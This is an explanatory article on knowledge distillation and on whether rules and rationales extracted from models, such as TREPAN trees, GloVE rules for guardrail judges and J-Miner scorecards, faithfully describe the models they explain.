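# Distilled rules and rationales as explanations of AI models

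## What distilled rules and rationales are, and which model they describe

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers distil models mainly to save money, since a small model costs less to run and fits on cheaper hardware. Large language models have widened the practice because they can also write down general rules, or reasons for single answers, and developers can train a student on that text as well. Because people can read the text, it is also used to explain how a model reaches its decisions. The two uses should be distinguished, because text that one model wrote may help to train another without being true of either.

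A news site might ask a large language model to label reader comments as acceptable or abusive and to give a one-sentence reason for each label. The site's engineers then train a small filter on this output and use it to screen new comments. When the filter blocks a comment and the commenter asks why, the site could give the large model's reason, a rule that an engineer has fitted to the filter's past decisions, or a reason that the filter generates. All three might read well, but the first is a claim about the large model and the other two are claims about the filter, and different evidence would refute each.

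Researchers have built filters like this. In *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write reasons why posts were or were not offensive, then trained much smaller language models on those reasons. Large models also label comments in ways their users would not expect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the labels of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic and "They're lecturing a fence post" not toxic, although both compare the same listener to a fence post. The study looked only at labels and did not collect reasons or train a smaller model. But if the site's large model behaved like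 this and gave as its reason that the comment insults someone, that reason would fit the comment but leave out the word that changed the label.

### Distillation and its loss

A classifier such as the filter computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, put a temperature T into that function:

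qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and qᵢ is its probability. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature flattens the probabilities. The student learns to match the teacher's flattened probabilities, which are called soft targets.

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Suppose the teacher scores "abusive" 8 points above "acceptable" for a vicious insult and 4 points above it for a snide remark. At temperature 1, the probabilities of "abusive" are 0.9997 and 0.982, both close to a hard label of 1. At temperature 4, they are 0.88 and 0.73, so the student can learn that the teacher rates the remark as milder.

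The student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, combines the soft targets with the correct label where someone has supplied one:

L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q′)

H is the cross-entropy, which is minus the sum over the classes of the target probability times the logarithm of the student's probability. Here p is the teacher's soft targets, q is the student's output at the same temperature, y is the correct label, and q′ is the student's output at temperature 1, which is used after training. The weight α sets how much the teacher's targets count relative to the label. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the label. The gradients from the soft targets shrink as 1/T², so without the factor T², changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

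For the snide remark, suppose the human label is "abusive", α is 0.9, T is 4, and the half-trained student has a logit gap of 1. The student's softened probability for "abusive" is 0.56, and the teacher's is 0.73. The cross-entropy is 0.643 with the soft targets and 0.313 with the label, so the loss is 0.9 × 16 × 0.643 + 0.1 × 0.313, or 9.29. If training widens the student's gap to 4, the loss falls to 8.39, and it reaches its minimum at a gap slightly above 4. A student trained on the label alone would have no such minimum, because widening the gap always lowers the label term.

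Soft targets help less in two-class problems. Hinton and colleagues saw much of the value of soft targets in the relative probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, an image of a BMW is more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. A filter with two labels has only one wrong answer per comment, so the soft target conveys only a degree of confidence. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that even this information can be lost, because a very confident teacher's soft targets look like hard labels. A language model that returns just the word "abusive" supplies no probabilities, so the student trains on the word.

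The method works well by its own standard. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. It could also learn the large network's behaviour on a digit missing from its own training data. When they removed every 3 from that data, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias term.

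Hinton and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a "learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". On that view, a student that produces the same outputs as its teacher has all of the teacher's knowledge, even if it computes them differently. The loss depends only on the student's outputs, not on how it computes them. So even if the filter matches the large model well, the two may respond to different features of a comment.

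### Rules and rationales

A rule is an explicit condition that yields a decision and applies to many inputs, such as "block any comment that contains a word on this list". A rationale is a reason given for one answer, and it can be selected or written. A selected rationale consists of words from the input. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network component to choose short fragments of a text and another to predict from those fragments alone. They used no human-made rationales in training. A written rationale is free text, and it is called a chain of thought when a model produces it before the answer.

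*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) shows a selected and a written rationale for the same item. The premise says that a race dog runs on the track, the hypothesis says that it runs around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". The selected rationale marks words in the two sentences. The written rationale states that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Neither sentence contains that fact, so written rationales can make arguments that selected ones cannot.

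Selected rationales are easier to test, because a tester can delete the chosen words and run the model again. A written explanation, such as the sentence about yards and race tracks, can't be tested this way because it isn't a selection of words from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three properties that researchers want selected rationales to have: compactness, sufficiency (the chosen words support the prediction by themselves) and comprehensiveness (no other words support it). For example, one review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to waste more words on it. The two quoted words are sufficient but not comprehensive, since the refusal also signals a bad review.

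### Which model an explanation is about

To describe the filter as it stands, an engineer can run it on many comments, record its decisions, and fit a decision tree or a short list of rules to them. The result is a surrogate, a simpler model that people read in place of the filter. It describes the filter because it is fitted to the filter's decisions. It can be wrong by disagreeing with the filter, for example by blocking a comment that the filter lets through. It can also match the filter's decisions and still misstate what they depend on. Suppose the rule checks for insults but the filter responds to the word "you". If the two mostly occur together in the test comments, the rule will still predict the filter's decisions well.

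When a teacher's rules or rationales serve as training material, they describe at most the teacher. A rationale is a false account of the teacher if the teacher's label does not depend on the stated reason. The way the text is produced can also make it a poor description of the teacher. Yang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5's reasons only where the label that followed from them matched the human one. In one variant, they put human annotators' notes on the targeted group and the implied meaning into the prompt, so the output was partly an expansion of those notes. Such text may be excellent teaching material but a poor record of how GPT-3.5 judges a post unaided. It is not evidence about the student until someone examines the trained student.

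The literature does not always distinguish this from describing an existing model. In *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, Acharya, Velasquez and Song (2024) contrast ordinary distillation, which leaves the student a black box, with distillation through rules, trees and other readable forms, which they say gives insight into the student's decisions. That is true if the student consists of the rules and applies them line by line. But the survey also covers neural students trained on text that a large model generated, and readable training data do not make a neural network readable.

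The filter can also write its own rationale with each decision, as do Yang and colleagues' students and the models of 3 and 8 billion parameters in *SMARTER* (2025), a more recent system for detecting toxic posts. This rationale is about the student, even if the teacher shaped its phrasing. It is false as an account of the decision if the filter would have given the same label without the feature that the rationale names. Yang and colleagues trained their students to output the label before the reasons, so the words of the reasons cannot have helped to produce the label, though they may still describe a consideration that did.

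### What makes an explanation good, and at what

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates, while accuracy is the share on which an output matches the correct label. Suppose an engineer tries a rule and the filter on 1,000 fresh comments. If they agree on 930, the rule's fidelity is 93%. If the filter matches the moderators' labels on 850, the filter's accuracy is 85%. A rule with perfect fidelity would repeat all 150 of the filter's mistakes, as it should, because its purpose is to describe the filter. Correcting those mistakes in the rule would make it more accurate but lower its fidelity.

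Neither figure shows whether an explanation is true to the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Earlier work had often confused the two. Their example of a plausible explanation that may not be faithful comes from a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce text that people find fitting, but nothing guarantees that the text matches the model's decision. Much the same is true of the filter's own reasons. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, "Blocked because the comment says 'you' four times" might be exactly right and still strike the reader as absurd.

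Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation than with none, because the judge takes it for the model's reasoning. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgments of an explanation's quality, since anyone able to tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, still instructs annotators to score faithfulness from 1 to 5 after seeing a text, the highlighted words and the predicted label. Annotators can't tell from these what the model would have done with other words, so their scores seem to measure only plausibility. The same is true of the marks out of ten that GPT-4 gave to explanations from Yang and colleagues'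 student models.

Measurements support the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to highlight the words that justified calling a post hateful or offensive, and trained a recurrent network whose attention weights were meant to match the highlights. They then selected the words most important to the network, first by attention weight and then with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single input. The attention weights matched the human highlights more closely, scoring 0.841 against LIME's 0.685, where 1 is a perfect match. But deleting the words LIME chose lowered the network's probability for its own label by 0.343, compared with 0.281 for the words chosen by attention. The attention-based selection was therefore more plausible but, on this measure, less faithful, even though the network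 and its labels were the same in both cases.

Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one version, in which people see an input and its explanation and guess the decision. The filter could score perfectly by writing "this comment is abusive because it insults someone", which gives the label away. In a harder test, people predict the decision on a counterfactual, a changed version of the input. A reader who believes the filter's stated reason will expect the filter to block both fence-post comments, and will be wrong if the filter has inherited Haiku's habit.

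Rewriting the pronoun is also an intervention, a deliberate change to an input, a rationale or an internal state that shows what the output depends on. When Yue and Vance rewrote pronouns in bulk, changing "you" to the third person in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread cut Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%, and changing "they" to "you" in similarly placed comments raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. The pronoun therefore affects the label, but it is not the only cause, since about two thirds of the flags remained when "you" was removed.

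Tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions of their own, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the published ones:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Deletion tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is doubtful for language, where "not" changes the meaning of the words around it. Fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only if matching predictions imply matching reasoning. Distillation gives reason to doubt this, because its loss measures whether differently built networks agree, regardless of how they reach their predictions. Low fidelity is therefore stronger evidence against a surrogate than high fidelity is in its favor.

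Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to pass such tests on every input. An explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so the two will disagree on some inputs. They propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a particular task and particular inputs. For example, the filter's reasons might be a fair guide to how it treats slurs but a poor guide to how it treats a polite reply that contains "you" three times.

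## Recovering rules from a trained model

An engineer who wants readable rules for the comment filter can fit them to its recorded decisions. This works with any model that answers queries, including one that a company offers only over the internet. She can also write rules over the numbers that the filter computes between receiving a comment and returning a label, but this requires a copy of the model. Either way, the result is a surrogate, which researchers judge mainly by its fidelity.

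### TREPAN: a tree grown by querying a network

Many surrogates are decision trees. A tree tests a condition at each inner node and gives a label at each leaf. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) point out in *REASONX* that the path to a leaf is therefore a conjunction of conditions, as in "if a comment contains an insult and addresses another reader, block it". Each leaf also has its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the model gives the leaf's label to an input that reaches that leaf. A reader can use it to tell which branches predict the model's labels well and which are little better than a guess.

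The usual algorithms grow a decision tree from a fixed set of labelled examples, so deeper nodes have fewer examples to base a split on. A thousand comments split evenly four times leave only about 60 at each node. TREPAN, the algorithm Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoids this shortage by generating as many new inputs as it needs and using the trained network as an oracle to label them.

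TREPAN starts by running the network on its own training examples and replacing the true labels with the network's outputs. From then on the tree's target is the network, mistakes included. The algorithm keeps a queue of nodes that it could still split, and it always takes the node where a split could add the most fidelity:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose 30% of comments reach one node, where the tree matches the network 80% of the time, and 5% reach another, where it matches only half the time. The scores are 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, so TREPAN splits the first node first, even though the tree matches the network less often at the second.

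Before splitting a node, TREPAN collects a minimum number of instances there, which Craven and Shavlik set at 1,000. If too few training examples reach the node, the algorithm generates the rest. It draws a random value for every feature, subject to the conditions on the path from the root, and uses the network to label each instance. The draws follow each feature's distribution in the training data, but TREPAN models each feature separately, so the generated instances don't reflect correlations between features. For the filter, it might generate a three-word comment containing five insults, and the tree would then use some of its few nodes to match the filter's behaviour on comments that nobody writes.

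To choose the split, TREPAN first finds the single test that best separates the classes by a standard measure. It then tries to extend that test into an "m-of-n" test, which is true when at least m of n listed conditions are true. At each step, it adds a condition and either keeps m the same or raises it by one. A split for the filter might read "at least 2 of: contains an insult, addresses another reader, is all in capitals". Writing the same test with "and" and "or" would require listing all three pairs of conditions.

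TREPAN limits the growth of its tree in two ways. It makes a node a leaf when it is highly likely that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same label. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, it queries the network until there is less than a 5% chance that the most common class makes up less than 95% of the node. It also caps the number of internal nodes. Craven and Shavlik set this cap at 15 to keep the tree readable, since in some domains a tree would have to be very large to match its network closely.

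TREPAN was tested on diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA (stretches where the copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding regions, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units in a single layer. The trees' fidelity was 94.1% for heart disease, 85.7% for promoters, 92.4% for protein-coding regions and 95.9% for members of Congress. On every task the extracted tree was more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms learned directly from the data, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. For protein-coding regions, one of those algorithms, C4.5, reached 90.3% accuracy with an average of 155 inner nodes, while TREPAN reached 91.4% with 10 nodes, each containing a more complex test.

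The published figures also show how many of the network's mistakes each tree repeats. On a task with two classes, if the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of cases that both get wrong is therefore

(network's error rate + tree's error rate − disagreement rate) / 2

For heart disease, the tree and the network are both wrong in (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2, or 13.9%, of cases, so the tree repeats about 90% of the network's mistakes. For promoters, both are wrong in (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.8%, of cases, so the tree repeats only 40% of the network's mistakes. The promoter tree is nearly as accurate as its network, but it would be of little use for finding out where the network goes wrong.

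Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, later distilled networks into trees of a different kind. An inner node i of a soft decision tree computes a probability of taking one branch instead of choosing a branch outright:

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(wᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The filter wᵢ and the bias bᵢ are learned numbers, σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharp the choice is. *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) explains that each leaf holds a learned distribution over the classes. A soft tree trained with the network's help generalised better than one trained on the data alone. Analytics India Magazine reported 96% accuracy on handwritten digits for the distilled tree, 94% for a tree trained without the network, and 99% for the network. The gain came with some loss of readability, because each filter weighs all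 the pixels at once and a reader has to interpret a picture of weights at every node. Frosst and Hinton also meant the tree to replace the network in use. An explanation read off such a tree accurately describes the tree's own decisions, even if the network would have decided differently.

### CLoVE and GloVE: from single judgements to a policy

TREPAN needs features whose values it can draw at random. This doesn't work for text, because words drawn independently rarely form a coherent comment, so methods for language models have to build their rules from something else. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) uses short phrases called concepts, such as "violent language". The paper studies large language models that judge text, in particular guardrail models that label a prompt harmful or harmless before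 a chatbot answers it. One algorithm, CLoVE, explains single judgements, and another, GloVE, merges these explanations into a set of rules for the judge as a whole.

CLoVE works in three steps for each possible label. First, a separate language model, the generator, writes an argument for the label and condenses it into a few concepts. Then LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, identifies the words that pushed the judge towards that label. Finally, another language model, the verifier, discards every concept that those words do not support. The remaining concepts form an explanation with a BECAUSE part for the judge's label and a DESPITE part for the alternative.

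In the worked example, a prompt asks how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, and the judge wrongly labels it harmful. LIME selects "cut off" as evidence for "harmful" and "fish" and "cooking" as evidence for "harmless". The finished explanation is that the prompt is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". An engineer can see from this that the judge's criterion is too broad and that an exception for cooking would help.

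The example also shows how loose the verification can be. The words "fish" and "cooking" support "culinary context", but the verifier also accepted "genuine inquiry", and it is hard to see how they support that. LIME reruns the judge on altered text, so the selected words have some connection to the judge's behaviour, but the link from those words to a concept rests only on another language model's assessment. None of the three steps tests whether adding or removing a concept changes the judge's label, although Gajcin and colleagues claim that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are causally sufficient to flip the outcome.

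GloVE starts from a graph whose nodes are concepts, with links between concepts that appeared in the same explanation. It finds a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label, and a language model proposes several common names for them. A tool called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each proposed name, as "stabbing" entails "violence". GloVE keeps the name that the most concepts entail with a probability above a set threshold, and merges those concepts under it. After many rounds, it extracts rules from the graph, such as "harmful IF weapon-making request DESPITE video game context". Such a rule applies when a text contains the IF concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts.

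To guarantee that the merged concepts stay true to the original ones, the paper gives a lower bound on their probability. After N rounds, the bound contains the factor tᴺ, where t is the threshold, so it weakens quickly. With a threshold of 0.9, the factor falls to 0.35 after ten rounds. Even a strong bound would show only how the names relate to the concepts beneath them, not whether the judge uses any of them.

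Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity for two judges, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard, on seven datasets of harmful and harmless text. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to important words. For Granite Guardian, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% and equalled or beat GELPE's on every dataset. For LlamaGuard, it ranged from 57% to 97%, and GloVE beat GELPE on only one dataset and tied on another. The highest scores are hard to interpret because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, where GloVE reached 95% or more for both judges, consist of harmful prompts. A rule that labels everything harmful would score well there against any judge that flags most of them. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful, GloVE's fidelity was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard.

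GloVE's results varied between runs. The full method matched Granite Guardian on 83% of the OpenAIMod dataset in the main comparison, but on only 74% in a separate experiment on the effect of FactReasoner. Small differences between methods therefore mean little. Removing FactReasoner, however, lowered fidelity to Granite Guardian from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests. For LlamaGuard, fidelity fell sharply on two datasets but rose on two others.

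The robustness tests altered 100 texts from each of five datasets. A language model surrounded the texts with unrelated content, elaborated on them or replaced words with synonyms, and simple scripts removed spaces, inserted punctuation, changed the case or swapped words. Gajcin and colleagues report that the rules held up well, with no drop in accuracy larger than 0.1. But they measured accuracy against the correct labels, and a surrogate should lose accuracy when its model does. When unrelated content surrounded the OpenAIMod texts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points while that of the rules rose by 4. On the full dataset, the two had been within a point of each other. If that was also true of the sample, their accuracies on the altered texts differed by more than 30 points, so they must have labelled at least 30% of those texts differently. The rules' greater robustness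 therefore makes them a worse description of how Granite Guardian handles such texts.

The team recruited 18 people from their own organisation for a user study and showed one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's. The participants read ten XSTest prompts and predicted whether the judge would call each one harmful. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%, and no group worked without rules, so the study didn't measure how much either set helped. GloVE's users rated its explanations as more useful (p = 0.04). Gajcin and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules. The rules' fidelity also limited their accuracy, since someone who applied the rules perfectly would still have mispredicted at least a quarter of the judge's decisions on XSTest.

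### What size costs the reader

A larger set of rules can match a model more closely, but it takes more work to read. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call simplicity a widely used proxy for transparency, and State and colleagues consider decision trees intelligible unless they are large. A recent tree for controlling a power grid gives an idea of how big a tree has to be to count as large.

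In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to run a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. When a line nears its limit, the network chooses among 219 actions, most of which reroute power by changing how equipment is connected inside a substation. To distil the network's policy into a decision tree, they collected states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its capacity and sampled three of the network's actions in each state. They then fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves to the samples.

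The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. A random forest of 100 larger trees matched the network's first choice only 63.3% of the time, and its 190,628 nodes are too many for a person to read. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the forest averaged over the conflicting sampled actions, while the smaller tree chose the most common one.

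The single tree has 199 nodes and is 18 levels deep. An operator can find out why it took one action by following at most 18 tests, which is tedious but possible. To know the whole policy, the operator would have to read all 99 tests and remember how they lead to 100 leaves. TREPAN capped its trees at 15 tests. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe their tree as small enough to inspect directly, but they show and discuss only its top three levels. The largest leaf there covers 89.6% of the samples, and its action is one reconfiguration of substation 8. The action for most of the smaller leaves is a reconfiguration of substation 3. That summary is easy to remember and may be all that an operator needs on most days. But blackouts are likely to start in the rare states, and the rules for those are spread over the deeper levels that the summary leaves out.

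The sampled data contained 149 different actions, but a tree with 100 leaves can recommend at most 100, so it omits at least 49. The network probably took some of these only rarely, but an operator reading the tree would not learn that it takes them at all.

The tree also relies on different information from the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each feature's values to measure how much each policy depends on it. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree mainly on which equipment was connected where. This method is less reliable when features are correlated, as these probably are, but the tree's top levels are consistent with the result because they test connections and not loads. An operator who took the tree as an explanation of the network would therefore check the connections when the network was responding mainly to the loads.

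The tree controlled the grid better than its teacher network, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, compared with 37 for the network. One likely reason is that the network had not finished learning and still chose somewhat at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The result is a good reason to use the tree, with safety checks, instead of the network. It also suggests that the two behave differently over a long run, even though they agree closely on single states.

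### J-Miner: rules over a model's internal states

None of these methods looks inside the model, though doing so can make rules easier to find, at least in theory. Learning a decision tree from queries alone is computationally hard, and the known algorithms become slow as the tree grows. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that uses a network's internal structure as well as its answers to turn it into a tree in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This relies on the assumption that the network's internal states already represent partial paths through such a tree.

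*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real language models. It fine-tunes Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, as a separate classifier for each of several tasks. Six of the tasks have two labels: spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, formality, sentiment in IMDB film reviews, toxicity in comments, and sarcasm in headlines. For each classifier, J-Miner then looks for a short list of internal variables, the same for every input, from which a simple rule can reproduce the classifier's decisions.

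A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Only the last layer's state normally feeds into the scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. J-Miner reads earlier layers as if they were the last one:

r = U · Norm(J · h)

Here h is the hidden state, and J is a matrix that estimates how a change at this layer would affect the last layer. Gao and colleagues computed J by averaging over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, separately from the classification tasks. Norm is the model's final rescaling step, U is the matrix that turns a final state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and r holds those scores.

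J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words for each input token at each layer from 14 to 23. It discards label names, such as "toxic" or "positive", so that a rule can't use the predicted label as a condition, and pools the remaining words into one set for the whole input. Each word becomes a variable that is 1 if the word is in the set and 0 otherwise. The word need not occur in the text, so a variable named "hate" shows only that "hate" scored highly somewhere inside the classifier, and the condition "not hate" means only that it did not.

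This gives hundreds or thousands of candidates per task. J-Miner drops any that appear in fewer than 3% of the inputs and ranks the others by how differently they behave under the classifier's two labels:

Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|

π₁(v) is the share of inputs with label 1 in which variable v is active, and π₀(v) is the same share for label 0. Suppose "bad" is active in 60% of the tweets that the classifier calls negative and 10% of those it calls positive. Then Δ is 0.5. Gao and colleagues prove that the best rule using v alone has a fidelity of ½ + Δ/2 when both classes count equally, which here is 75%. Finding the smallest set of variables that reaches a given fidelity is computationally hard, so J-Miner simply takes the top of the ranking, usually 16 variables. With two variables, this shortcut reached an average fidelity of 81.1%, against 82.1% for the best pair that an exhaustive search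 could find.

J-Miner then fits one of two kinds of rule to the classifier's predictions. A Boolean rule joins at most five conditions with "and" and "or". A linear scorecard gives each variable a weight and adds up the active ones:

z = b + w₁c₁ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Each c is 1 or 0, b is a starting score, and the rule predicts label 1 if z is above zero. For toxicity, b is negative, so the rule labels a comment non-toxic unless enough variables such as "hate" are active.

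The worked example is the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", which the sentiment classifier labels negative. The variables "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are all active, although the tweet contains only "bad". "Amazing" comes from the token positions of "soooo", perhaps because people write "soooo" in both praise and complaint. In the scorecard, "amazing" adds to the score, but "bad" and "worse" subtract more. The total is −2.255, so the scorecard also predicts "negative". The Boolean rule makes the same prediction because it predicts "positive" only if "bad" and "worse" are both inactive.

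The table shows what share of the classifier's decisions on unseen inputs each kind of rule reproduced. The literal-word rule is a scorecard built the same way from 16 words that occur in the text itself.

| Task | One variable | 16 variables, scorecard | Boolean rule, up to five conditions | 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment (tweets) | 69.8% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 62.3% |
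| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 76.0% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 71.7% |

Fidelity varies widely between tasks. One variable is nearly enough for spam, but for sarcasm it barely improves on always giving the more common label, which would match 54.8% of decisions. Using 64 variables raises fidelity on sarcasm to 82.8% but makes the scorecard four times as long. J-Miner had its smallest advantage over literal words on HateXplain, the three-label hate-speech dataset of Mathew and colleagues, where the scorecard matched 66.0% of decisions and the literal words matched 65.3%. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of the two-label tasks with five other models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families, and the internal variables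 beat literal words every time, by at least 11.5 percentage points.

#### What the variables mean

The variables are named with ordinary words, but on average only 9.8% of activations occurred when the named word was in the text. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards using only the remaining activations, average fidelity was 88.6%, almost the same as before. When they used only the activations where the named word appeared, it fell to 63.3%. So the rules depend on more than whether the named words appear, and the names give only a rough idea of what else is involved.

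Other ways of reading the same hidden states worked about as well. Average fidelity on four tasks was 89.9% for J-Miner's readout, 90.8% for a simpler readout without the matrix J, and 91.7% for a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks hidden states down into many features. But only 24 of the simpler readout's 64 variables were complete English words, compared with 63 of J-Miner's. The others were fragments such as "pekt" or pieces of non-English scripts. Gao and colleagues preferred J-Miner's readout because people can read its variables and compare them with the input. That is a sensible reason, but "amazing" and "worse" are still only one of several descriptions that predict the classifier about equally well. Vidal and Ferry describe the same situation among ordinary models, many of which can be equally accurate while relying on different features.

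#### Whether the rule follows the classifier's mistakes

A rule for detecting toxicity will agree with a good toxicity classifier most of the time just because both are often right. The classifier's mistakes are a stricter test, since a rule can match them only by also giving the wrong label. On the six two-label tasks, the classifiers made 281 mistakes on unseen inputs. J-Miner's scorecards repeated 186 of them, or 66.2%, while the literal-word rules repeated 50.9%. Based on the published figures, the scorecards matched about 90% of the classifiers' correct decisions. They are therefore much better at predicting the classifiers' correct decisions than their mistakes, which are usually what someone inspecting a model wants to find.

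Gao and colleagues also kept the same 16 variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions. Average fidelity was 88.7%, compared with 88.8% for the original weights, and the refitted rules still repeated 63.7% of the classifier's mistakes. The variables may well carry information about the classifier's errors, because they come from inside it and J-Miner used its predictions to help choose them. But the weights could have come from the correct labels alone with almost no loss of fidelity, so they are weak evidence of how this particular classifier combines its evidence, even though the scorecard presents them as showing this.

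#### Running the rule without the classifier

To run the rules without the classifier, Gao and colleagues kept the scorecard fixed and trained a small language model with 33 million parameters, the reader, to predict the 16 variables from the text. When the reader was trained only to predict the variables, the scorecard's decisions matched the classifier's 91.1% of the time. This rose to 93.3% when the reader was also trained on the classifier's soft targets. Both rates were higher than the 88.8% the scorecard achieved with the true values of the variables.

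The improvement came from the direction of the readers' errors, not from predicting the variables well. On F1, a measure where 1 means perfect recovery, the first reader scored 0.686 and the second 0.655, and each got all 16 variables right on fewer than one input in five. When the second reader's errors changed the score, they moved it towards the classifier's verdict 91% of the time. In the "soooo bad" example, the reader that had learned only the variables dropped "amazing", the only positive evidence, and switched on seven more negative variables. The score went from −2.255 to −8.782, and the label was still correct.

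The effect is clearest for sarcasm. The scorecard matched 75.0% of the classifier's decisions when given the true variables and 89.3% when given the second reader's predictions, although the reader's F1 on those variables was only 0.363. The reader seems to predict the verdict first and then choose values for the variables that fit it. Gao and colleagues note a related problem, label leakage, in concept bottlenecks, which are models that make every decision through a layer of named concepts. If the news site ran such a reader in place of its filter, the scorecard would still list reasons for every blocked comment, but many of them would not match anything the filter had computed.

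#### Deleting the words behind a variable

The most direct evidence that the variables affect the classifier's output comes from deleting words from the text. For each input, Gao and colleagues found the active variable that contributed most to the score and deleted the words at the positions where it appeared. The sign of the variable's weight predicts which way this deletion should move the classifier's own score. As a control, they deleted the same number of words at random.

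In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" appeared at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting them changed the classifier's score from +7.00 (toxic) to −6.13 (non-toxic) and the rule's score from +4.24 to −1.31. Deleting "won" and "best" instead changed neither classification. Most inputs gave less clear results. Averaged over the six tasks, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction in about 61% of cases after a targeted deletion and 48% after a random one. The gap of 12.45 percentage points was statistically reliable on every task. About a third of the inputs were unsuitable for the test, for example because no variable was active or the deletion would have removed at least half the words.

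The test shows that J-Miner finds words the classifier responds to. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one variable, because deleting words changes everything the classifier computes from them. In the toxic comment, three other variables switched off together with "hate". To find out whether "hate" itself made the difference, a researcher would have to leave the text unchanged and alter only the part of the hidden state that corresponds to that variable.

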